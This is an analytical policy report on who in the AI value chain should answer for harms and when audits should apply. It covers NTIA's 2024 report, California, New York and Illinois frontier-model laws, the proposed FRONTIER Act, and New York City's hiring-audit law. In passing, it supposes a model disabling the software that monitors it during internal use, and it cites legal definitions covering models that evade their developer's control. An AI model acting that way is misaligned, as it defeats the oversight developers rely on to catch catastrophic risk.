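# Who in the AI value chain should be held accountable, and what level of risk should trigger an audit

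## The two questions and the terms needed to answer them

AI accountability means making organisations answer for the risks and harms of the AI systems they build or use. Governments pursue it by requiring those organisations to keep records, publish information, test their systems or let outsiders inspect them, with fines or lawsuits for those that fail to comply. But hardly any AI system comes from one organisation. One company trains a model, another builds a product on top of it, and a third uses the product on members of the public, often with data and computing power supplied by others. Policymakers call this sequence the AI value chain. Anyone drafting an accountability law has to decide which organisations in the chain it will bind, and how risky a system must be before the heavier duties apply, especially the duty to undergo an audit.

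In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) put both questions to the public in a request for comment in the Federal Register (2023). NTIA is a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Question 15a was "Where in the value chain should accountability efforts focus?" Question 17 was about how duties should vary with the risk of the technology or setting, and it ended with "how should risk be calculated and by whom?" NTIA listed the two questions separately, but answering either one narrows the possible answers to the other.

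### One model, two harms

Suppose a company, the developer, trains a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and serve as the base of many products. A software firm pays for access to the model and uses it to build a tool that scores job applications. The firm is an integrator because it builds another company's model into its own product. A supermarket chain buys the tool to screen applicants for warehouse work, which makes it the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The tool gives a well-qualified woman a low score, and the supermarket turns her down.

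The fault could lie almost anywhere. The model may give low scores to people with employment gaps because of the text the developer trained it on. The integrator may have tuned the tool on the hiring records of firms that rarely hired women. Or the tool may work well enough for office jobs, but the supermarket used it for warehouse jobs and set the pass mark so high that no one read most of the applications.

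Each organisation also has different information. The developer knows how it trained the model but may not know that anyone uses it to screen job applications. The integrator knows how the scoring works, and the supermarket knows who applied and whom it hired. The applicant knows only that she didn't get the job. NTIA raised several of these gaps in the Federal Register notice. A developer that trains a tool on a customer's data may not know how the customer collected it, a newly built hiring tool has no track record to examine, and a vendor may hold data that the employer under audit lacks. An auditor could therefore have the supermarket's full cooperation and still not get the data it needs.

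The integrator and the supermarket seem best placed to address this harm. They can run the tool on realistic applications, lower the pass mark, or have a person read the rejected applications. The developer could also test its model for bias, but it would have to guess how the supermarket would use the model, out of thousands of possible uses.

Now suppose a criminal uses the same model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and write the code to exploit it. The hiring firm and the supermarket are not involved. The criminal has already broken the law and can't be expected to commission an audit. Of the organisations in the chain, the developer has by far the most control. It can measure how much the model helps an attacker before releasing it, train it to refuse, and close suspicious accounts. But if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and alter its trained parameters, the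 developer loses most of that control on the day of release.

So the best-placed organisation depends on the harm, even when the model is the same. A law that bound only deployers would do little about the hospital case. If it bound only developers, it would make the company that knows least about the hiring case responsible for it. In some cases, more than one organisation is well placed. If the attacker had used a coding assistant sold by an integrator, the integrator could also have watched for misuse.

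NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) distinguishes two main roles, upstream developers and downstream deployers, but counts a deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) as a downstream developer. Under this scheme, the software firm with the hiring tool can be both a deployer and a developer.

### Disclosure, assessment, audit and liability

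"Accountable" can mean several different obligations, and people who argue over who should be accountable often have different ones in mind.

Disclosure means giving information to the customers, regulators or members of the public who need it. The integrator might tell the supermarket that it tested the tool on office jobs only. Disclosure takes little effort, but NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) states, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." If the supermarket ignores the warning and no regulator asks about it, the applicant is no better off.

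An assessment is a review of a system's risks, usually by the organisation responsible for it. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) weighed self-assessment against outside review. It observed that insiders have the access they need and more mature methods than outside evaluators. But insiders may also go easy on themselves. The engineering body IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest". Publishing the results does not easily solve this, since the software trade group BSA warned that firms forced to publish would look less hard for problems. BSA has an interest in saying so, but the incentive it describes is real enough.

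An audit is a review against stated criteria. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) reserves the word for independent evaluations, and this report does the same, although some companies speak of auditing themselves. Audits differ in scope. An auditor might check only that the hiring tool does what the vendor claims, or might check whether it discriminates, regardless of the vendor's claims. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) treats independence as a spectrum that depends partly on whether the company under review controls which systems the reviewer examines and what questions the reviewer may ask. An outside firm is only weakly independent if the integrator hires it, pays it and picks the applications it reviews.

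Liability is legal responsibility for harm, usually imposed by a court after the harm has happened. It works by making companies fear a later ruling, but it doesn't require them to check anything in advance. By itself, this is weak protection for the rejected applicant. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) notes that people who suffer discrimination in hiring may find it hard to prove, or even recognise, that an AI system played a part. Disclosure and audits can supply the missing evidence, but The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, cautioned NTIA about "liability-washing", in which a company buys an audit mainly to escape blame.

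A single law can place these duties on different organisations. It might require the developer to make disclosures, the integrator to undergo an audit and the supermarket to pay damages. Someone can think developers should have to make disclosures without thinking they should pay damages for every bad hiring decision.

### What can set off a duty

A trigger is the legal condition that makes a duty apply. Triggers come in four kinds, and NTIA's documents contain an example of each.

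- A use trigger depends on what people do with the system: New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools.
- A model trigger depends on a property of the model, such as its capability or the computing power that went into training it: President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required disclosures to the government from developers of certain models more capable than any then released.
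- A company trigger depends on the size or reach of the business: the European Union requires audits of very large online platforms.
- An event trigger depends on something having happened: in a 2022 settlement over children's privacy, the games company Epic Games had to accept assessments by independent auditors.

A trigger is of little use unless the organisation it binds can tell in time whether it has been met. The supermarket knows that it is hiring, but it has no way of knowing how many arithmetic operations went into training the model behind the tool it bought. A legislator who decides to bind deployers therefore has reason to choose a use trigger, perhaps with an exemption for small employers.

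The developer, by contrast, knows how much computing power it used and can test the model's capabilities, but before release it cannot list what its customers will do with the model. A trigger based on use can bind the developer only if it has declared an intended use or its customers have to report back. This is partly why legislators who target developers use triggers based on computing power, capability or revenue, as several US states have done for the most advanced models.

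Company triggers are the easiest to check, since revenue and user numbers appear in ordinary business records, and they can apply at any point in the chain. But they can miss a small company with a dangerous system and catch a giant one with a trivial system. Event triggers can also apply anywhere, but they come too late to protect the first victim. They also depend on somebody noticing the harm, which is likely when a hospital's network goes down but less likely when one application among thousands is wrongly rejected.

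None of the four directly measures risk. A true risk threshold would set a level of likelihood and severity of harm above which the duty applies. Computing power and revenue are proxies that are easy to measure but only loosely tied to harm. A listed use, such as hiring, gives some idea of how badly a mistake could hurt a person, but very little idea of how often a particular tool makes mistakes.

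### What NTIA concluded

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, including about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Nearly half of the organisations were from industry. NTIA published its report on 27 March 2024.

NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable. Developers make the critical early decisions, have privileged knowledge and may be best able to manage certain risks. Deployers determine the context in which a system is used, which shapes its effects, and they may alter the system or use it in ways that nobody upstream intended. Some commenters had wanted more focus on one group. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had urged regulators to concentrate on the operators of algorithms, arguing that operators make the decisions that matter most to society. NTIA preferred that information flow both ways, with developers telling deployers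 what a system is for and deployers reporting back on how they changed it and what it did.

The agency favoured setting requirements by tiers of risk. NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) gives one commenter's version, "baseline plus", in which every system meets some minimum standard and riskier ones meet additional requirements. But commenters had proposed two different ways to set the tiers, by a system's effect on people's rights or safety or by a model's capability. The hiring tool would rank high by the first measure and, if it ran on a modest model, low by the second. NTIA described both with approval and did not choose between them.

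NTIA (2024) also recommended compulsory independent audits for high-risk systems. In the fact sheet, it said that federal agencies "should require" them, but in the full report it said only that agencies should require independent evaluations "as needed" and that high-risk systems should face them "in some circumstances". The softer wording responds to objections in the comments. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, though the Certification Working Group called the cost modest beside that of developing a system. The research group GovAI pointed out that very few people can audit the most advanced models. Goodman accepted that auditing every high-risk system might not yet be feasible and that some requirements might have to wait, but argued that making audits compulsory would help the auditing trade mature. That may be right, but firms that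 must buy audits before good standards exist may buy poor ones, and NTIA had warned in its request for comment that narrow audits can create a false sense of assurance.

### What it left open

NTIA never defined where high risk begins. Its administrator, Alan Davidson, told reporters that high risk would differ by sector, according to Axios (2024). In Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), he gave the example of systems that directly affect physical safety or health. The hiring tool directly affects neither, but it plainly falls within the report's own phrase, "rights or safety". The report largely leaves it to federal agencies to calculate the risk, through "holistic assessments" fitted to the context of use. This approach suits a hiring tool well enough but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that has not yet reached its users.

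NTIA also left open how responsibility should be divided along the chain. It wrote that the question would need "attention and elaboration elsewhere", and it set liability aside as "largely beyond the scope" of the report. The comments it had received on liability conflicted, in line with the commenters' roles in the chain. Anthropic, which trains models, argued that holding developers solely responsible could hinder progress. Salesforce, which sells customisable AI tools to businesses, argued that the customer decides how to use them and so bears the responsibility.

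*Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation*, a hostile review from From the New World, accused NTIA of spreading accountability across the whole chain without giving one argument for intervening in most of the stages between a model's training and its final deployment. This is overstated, since NTIA did point out that downstream companies can make a model more dangerous by fine-tuning it, which is an argument about those stages. The review's complaint about breadth is better supported, because NTIA never said which parts of the chain matter most.

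### What became of it

The NTIA report was not binding. The law firm Wiley told clients in *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation* that the report had no immediate or direct effect on the private sector and was a roadmap for federal agencies. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025. FedScoop reported that a later order directed agencies to revise or rescind the work that had come from Biden's order.

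In December 2025 Trump gave NTIA nearly the opposite job. He ordered the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme, and NTIA had 90 days to write the conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* reported that the administration would also identify state laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. Less than two years earlier, NTIA had recommended that both developers and deployers disclose more. Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026) noted that NTIA had still not issued its guidance on the money in late June 2026.

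At the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, but would not affect state rules for deployers and users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants state laws that are more protective to survive. Under the current wording, a state's power to impose a new audit duty on a company could depend on whether the company counts as a developer, and the firm that built the hiring tool could argue that it does.

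## The case for holding model developers to account

The first argument for holding developers accountable is that they know more about their models than their customers do. The developer of a model chose its training data, ran its safety tests and saw how it behaved before further training taught it to refuse dangerous requests. A software firm that rents the model for its hiring tool sees only the model's answers. The firm can test those answers, but it can't easily tell whether a persistent user could get round a refusal. It could ask the developer for more information, but a small customer has little leverage over a large supplier. For the worst risks, the developer also has good reason to refuse, because it should not send every customer a detailed account of how the model could help someone build a weapon. It can show that account to a regulator, or to an auditor who has agreed to keep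 it secret.

Only the developer can repair the underlying model. If the model scores applicants lower for gaps in employment, every hiring tool built on it may do the same. Each vendor has to find the problem for itself, which some never will, and can patch only its own product. When the developer corrects the model, the correction reaches every product that uses the new version, although some vendors stay on old versions and others undo the correction when they fine-tune.

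A model that can help a criminal attack a hospital is dangerous from the day outsiders can first use it, so somebody has to test it before then, while it has no deployers. A developer may also use a model internally for months, to write code or do research, without releasing it. During that time the developer is the only party in the value chain, and no customer could notice if a thief copied the model's parameters or the model disabled the software that monitors it.

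Model developers are also more practical to oversee, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, while thousands of employers can afford a hiring tool. A small public office could read every frontier developer's safety plan and question the people who wrote it, but it could never do this for every employer. Congressman Jay Obernolte took this approach in a federal bill he introduced in July 2026, which he said "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

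These arguments are most convincing for harms that are severe, hard to reverse, and result from a model's capabilities, regardless of who uses it. Three states have passed laws based on these arguments, and all three laws cover only harms of that kind.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes effect the same day. The Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for the bill and the Senate voted 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that legislators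 modelled much of it on the other two laws.

All three laws bind developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they reserve most duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of them binds the firm that built the hiring tool or the supermarket that bought it. The law firm Cooley found a common core of published safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reporting and enforcement by the state attorney general. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines for California and New York. The main differences are these:

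| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Large developers publish | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
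| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires it to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for deciding that a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the developer then applies, and how it protects unreleased model parameters from theft. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary, normally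 every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. This last duty covers the period before release, when no customer could be held accountable for the model.

Every frontier developer's report on a new model must include details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

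Illinois defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The hospital attack might not qualify, however much damage it did, because a criminal directs the model throughout and the Illinois list doesn't include help with a cyberweapon.

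The incident rules have a similar gap. An Illinois developer with good reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred must tell the state within 72 hours, and must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose most capable model was stolen would have no duty under this part of the Act to tell anyone until someone was hurt.

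The penalties are small for the companies concerned. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for it, and the Act gives victims no new right to sue. If these laws change how developers behave, it will probably be because of what they require them to disclose, so it is important that somebody checks the published documents, and only Illinois requires such a check.

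### The Illinois audit duty, clause by clause

Section 10(d) of SB 315 requires every large developer to retain an outside auditor each year. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though the Act doesn't name any. It must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays its own auditor, and the Act doesn't create a licensing body, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

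The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Section 10 requires a developer to publish and follow its own framework, report on new models and send the state the summaries on internal use, so the auditor must find out whether the developer has done so. The clause does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough to keep people safe. A partial exception is that Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably compare a developer's public claims about a model with the results of its private tests.

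The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises and restricting copying and note-taking. Such rules make sense for documents that describe how to misuse a model, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of test results. The clause refers only to materials, so an auditor who wanted to interview staff or run new tests on a model would have to argue that the law implies a right to do so.

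The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must also set out the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The developer itself decides what to redact. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify what it removed. State officials also receive the redacted copy. They may ask for access to the report, but the Act grants this "with redactions", so they may never see the passages the developer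 removed.

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Illinois law requires the developer to have a framework from that same date, so an auditor in early 2028 will have almost no record of compliance with that law to examine. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine. A critical report is not itself an offence, but Cooley warned clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators".

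### Checking a plan or checking safety

Morrison Foerster described the Illinois reviews as "safety audits", but the clause requires less than that term suggests. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to withholding any model that succeeds in more than 90 per cent of a set of simulated attacks on computer networks. A new model succeeds in 85 per cent, and the developer releases it. An auditor checking compliance would find nothing wrong, whereas one checking safety would ask why the threshold is 90 per cent and whether a model that succeeds 85 per cent of the time already gives criminals serious help.

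Auditing only whether developers follow their own frameworks can also favor those that promise less. A developer that narrowly misses a strict limit it set for itself has broken its framework and may be fined, while a competitor that promised only to "consider" its test results passes. This gives developers a reason to weaken their frameworks when they next revise them. The duty to publish and justify changes offers some protection, because journalists and researchers can see when a developer weakens its promises, but it doesn't help if the framework was vague from the start.

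Still, there are good reasons to start with compliance. The auditor can compare a written promise with a record of what happened, and two competent auditors should reach the same answer. To judge safety, they would need a standard for how much risk is acceptable and a way to measure it, and experts disagree on both. A compliance audit can also catch serious failures that the public would otherwise probably never know about, such as a developer skipping a promised test to meet a launch date. So a clean Illinois audit should be good evidence that a developer keeps its word, but it will be little evidence that its models are safe.

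### The federal proposals of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, which would require audits of large AI developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that it was a discussion draft and had not been formally introduced in Congress. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license "independent verification organizations". Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one to verify that it followed its framework and to judge whether the framework was adequate. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported complaints from industry about an "aggressive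 auditing regime".

In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which assigns the two kinds of audit by company size. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, would need an annual compliance audit on much the same terms as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

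The compliance audit would have more force than its Illinois counterpart because the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not satisfy the law by following a framework with no substantive commitments. The auditor would also have an explicit right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents.

The licensed assessor of a very large developer would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was addressing any recommended corrections, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, a power that no state law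 ties to an audit.

It is less clear what the assessor would measure. The bill requires safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the model's benefits are worth $5 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes, but at 1 in 100 the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. An assessor would need to tell those two cases apart for a kind of event that has never happened. Taken literally, the standard would also let the developer of a very useful model skip a cheap precaution, as long as the benefits still exceeded the risk.

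The bill would give victims little recourse against an assessor that made a mistake. They could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The main sanction would be losing the licence. The government could revoke it if models the assessor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

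On 15 September, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supported the audit proposal in the FRONTIER Act. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the proposal at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside review of developers' work, but the company supported only "parts of" the bill.

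The bill was still before Congress at that point. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Both proposals would displace state law. For three years, the June draft would have overridden any state law specifically aimed at the development of AI models. Trahan's office described this as "federalizing" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) separately listed the laws that the draft would "preempt", such as a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. Congress would have replaced the three safety laws with similar federal duties, which state attorneys general could help enforce, but the training-data law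 would have had no federal equivalent for most developers. LawAI, a think tank, argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The July bill moved some way towards both. It added the emergency orders, and it would bar new state obligations only on transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for this version nevertheless states that the clause targets laws like the same three state acts. The word "new" could cause a dispute, since all three acts are already law and the Illinois audits have yet to begin. Developers would also have a year after the bill became law to publish federal frameworks, so if state duties lapsed at once, Californians would lose existing protections before the federal ones began.

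Illinois has offered Congress another model in SB 315, which lets a developer comply by following a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, but only if that regime includes independent audits. If Congress passed the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act without the preemption clause, the state could accept federal audits and keep its own law as a fallback.

### Uses that developers cannot foresee

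The most common objection to holding developers accountable is that a developer cannot anticipate what thousands of customers will do with its model. This objection would be very strong against a law that made the developer answer for every bad outcome. In the hiring example, neither the developer nor an auditor at its offices could have known how the supermarket would use the tool.

The three state laws mostly avoid this problem because they cover a few specified kinds of disaster rather than every possible use. A developer can investigate whether its model could contribute to one of these disasters before it has any customers. For example, to find out whether the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, the developer can question it and have biologists judge the answers. The Illinois definition also excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the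 model did not materially contribute to the harm.

But this reply succeeds only by conceding most cases. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do nothing for the rejected applicant. The argument that a developer can repair a flaw once for every product would also support requiring developers to test for common kinds of bias, which none of the three laws does. Such a requirement would be reasonable for flaws that appear across many uses. It could not replace checks on the finished hiring tool, because a model that passes general fairness tests can become unfair once a vendor tunes it on biased records.

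### Open-weight models

The objection about lost control is more serious when a developer lets anyone download a model. The developer can't close an abuser's account, because there are no accounts. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. It may never learn of an incident, in which case a 72-hour reporting deadline never starts. Illinois lets the public report incidents too, but that helps only if they can tell which model was involved.

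The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would face the same difficulty. An order against a model would extend to modified versions of it, but it would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. That seems to leave out a stranger who runs a downloaded copy at home. Even if the order did bind that person, officials would have to find them to enforce it.

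All of this weakens the case for duties after release but strengthens the case for duties before it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can release it cautiously, watch for misuse and restrict it if something goes wrong. A developer that releases the parameters has to get the decision right the first time. Its tests should also be more demanding, because users can fine-tune an open-weight model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and the developer needs to know what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

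The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this reasoning. It counts the release of a model's parameters as a "substantial modification" if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A developer that had sold access to a model for a year and then made it downloadable would have to publish a new report, including its risk assessments, by the day of release. Illinois also requires developers to report on a "substantially modified" model, but each developer decides what counts and explains how in its own framework. It could decide that making the same model downloadable does not modify it.

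For ordinary harms, open weights shift responsibility from the developer toward the integrator. An integrator that has downloaded a model can test it as thoroughly as it likes, alter it, and keep a version that no supplier can change without warning. It still doesn't know what was in the training data, but it can much less easily claim that only the developer could have found the flaw. If the hiring tool ran on an open-weight model, the firm that built the tool would have less reason to blame the model's developer for a bias the firm could have found and corrected.

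### Rules that large firms may welcome

Because OpenAI supports audits, people may suspect that big developers want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Audits do place a proportionally heavier burden on small companies, since an audit costs roughly the same however much a company sells.

The proposed thresholds would remove most of this problem. The FRONTIER Act would not require an audit of a start-up below its threshold for large developers. A developer just above it would have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The US Chamber of Commerce quoted NTIA a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars for an audit. Even at ten times that, a yearly audit would cost about 1 per cent of such a company's spending. The much more demanding safety assessments would apply only to the very largest developers, almost certainly including OpenAI, so the bill would be a poor way for OpenAI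 to burden its competitors.

A more plausible worry is that large developers want the preemption that comes with the audits more than the audits themselves. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, and a single federal standard would spare developers from tracking each one. That is a legitimate benefit, but its drawbacks depend on rules that officials have not yet written. The Commerce Department would set the minimum content of frameworks and decide who could be an assessor. It could also raise the coverage thresholds by regulation, but the bill gives it no power to lower them. If the department wrote weak requirements, developers would pass their audits easily, and states could not impose stricter requirements.

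## The case for holding deployers to account

The best argument for holding deployers accountable is the case of the rejected applicant, which the frontier laws don't cover. The supermarket chose to use a scoring tool, chose which jobs to use it for and set the pass mark. If it had made any of those decisions differently, she might have got an interview, even with the model and tool unchanged.

The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, urged NTIA to focus on operators, its word for deployers. Under its proposal, an operator would need controls to check that an algorithm works as intended and to correct any harmful results. If the algorithm harmed someone, the regulator would set the penalty according to whether the operator had meant to cause harm or been negligent. A supermarket that tested the algorithm on warehouse applications and monitored the results would face a smaller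 penalty than one that did neither.

Deployers are responsible for some decisions even when the software has no faults. The Center gave the example of two housing authorities that use AI to distribute money to families at risk of eviction. One tells its system to minimise the total number of evictions. The other tells its system to give the family at greatest risk as much help as possible, then move to the next family until the money runs out. Both systems can work perfectly and still help very different people. An auditor who checked the software for errors would find none, because the difference comes from how each authority chose to spend its money, and the authority has to answer for that choice.

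Deployers also have legal duties that predate AI. SIIA (2023), a trade association for software companies, told NTIA that Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, is "technology-neutral". An employer that discriminates against women in hiring breaks the law whether it uses a manager or a model to screen applicants. SIIA favoured self-assessment for most systems and opposed audit mandates that treat every system alike. It wanted sector regulators to decide what else to require of risky systems. But existing law does little for applicants who don't know that a tool scored them.

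The Center said in its comment that more than 700 companies, including over 30 per cent of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor's tools to screen résumés. It cited research suggesting that hiring can get worse overall when many firms share a tool, even a very accurate one, because they all make the same mistakes. The Center took this as a reason not to rush into regulation. But these shared mistakes are also a difficulty for its own position, because 700 employers, each checking its own results, may well miss them. An applicant whom the tool underrates may be rejected by all of them, while each employer sees only one rejection.

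The Center for Data Innovation has since made a narrower claim. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado accepted special rules for the few models that could cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, but wrote that rules on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data "attach to how people use a system, rather than how they build it". This claim is easier to defend, because its defenders don't have to explain what an employer could do about the attack on the hospital.

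### New York City's hiring law

The EU gives deployers some duties and providers larger ones, but New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies only to deployers. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the law made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or decide promotions must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Most employers lease these tools from vendors, but the city has no regulatory power over vendors based elsewhere.

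The law applies only when an employer uses such a tool to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways to meet the definition: relying on the tool's output alone, giving the output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The law therefore covers a supermarket that automatically rejects everyone below the pass mark. It wouldn't apply if the supermarket used the same software but gave the score the same weight as an interview and didn't let it overrule other conclusions.

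The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for warehouse jobs, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women pass. The selection rates are 30 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women. The women's impact ratio is therefore 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67, which means a woman is about two-thirds as likely as a man to pass. The auditor also compares racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of race and sex.

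Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. If 30 per cent of men pass, at least 24 per cent of women would have to pass to meet that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The supermarket could publish its ratio of 0.67, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although a lawyer for the rejected women could use the figure in a discrimination case.

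The ratio also depends on the pass mark. If the supermarket lowered it until 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women passed, the ratio would rise to 0.83 without any change to the software. This supports the case for auditing deployers, because someone who tested only the vendor's product would have no single ratio to report. But the city partly undermined this advantage by letting employers pool their data with other customers of the same vendor. An employer that contributes a little data to a large pool can publish ratios that mostly reflect hiring at other companies.

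### Why an employer's silence means so little

In the autumn of 2023, about four months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. The students investigated 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. For each employer, a student spent up to 30 minutes searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and contacted employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

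They found 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a posted notice, but only 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The study can't establish that this is mass evasion, although it looks like it. An employer that posted nothing might not use a hiring tool, might use one in a way the law doesn't cover, or might never have heard of the law. It might also have commissioned an audit and hidden the result, or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, because only the employer knows whether the law applies.

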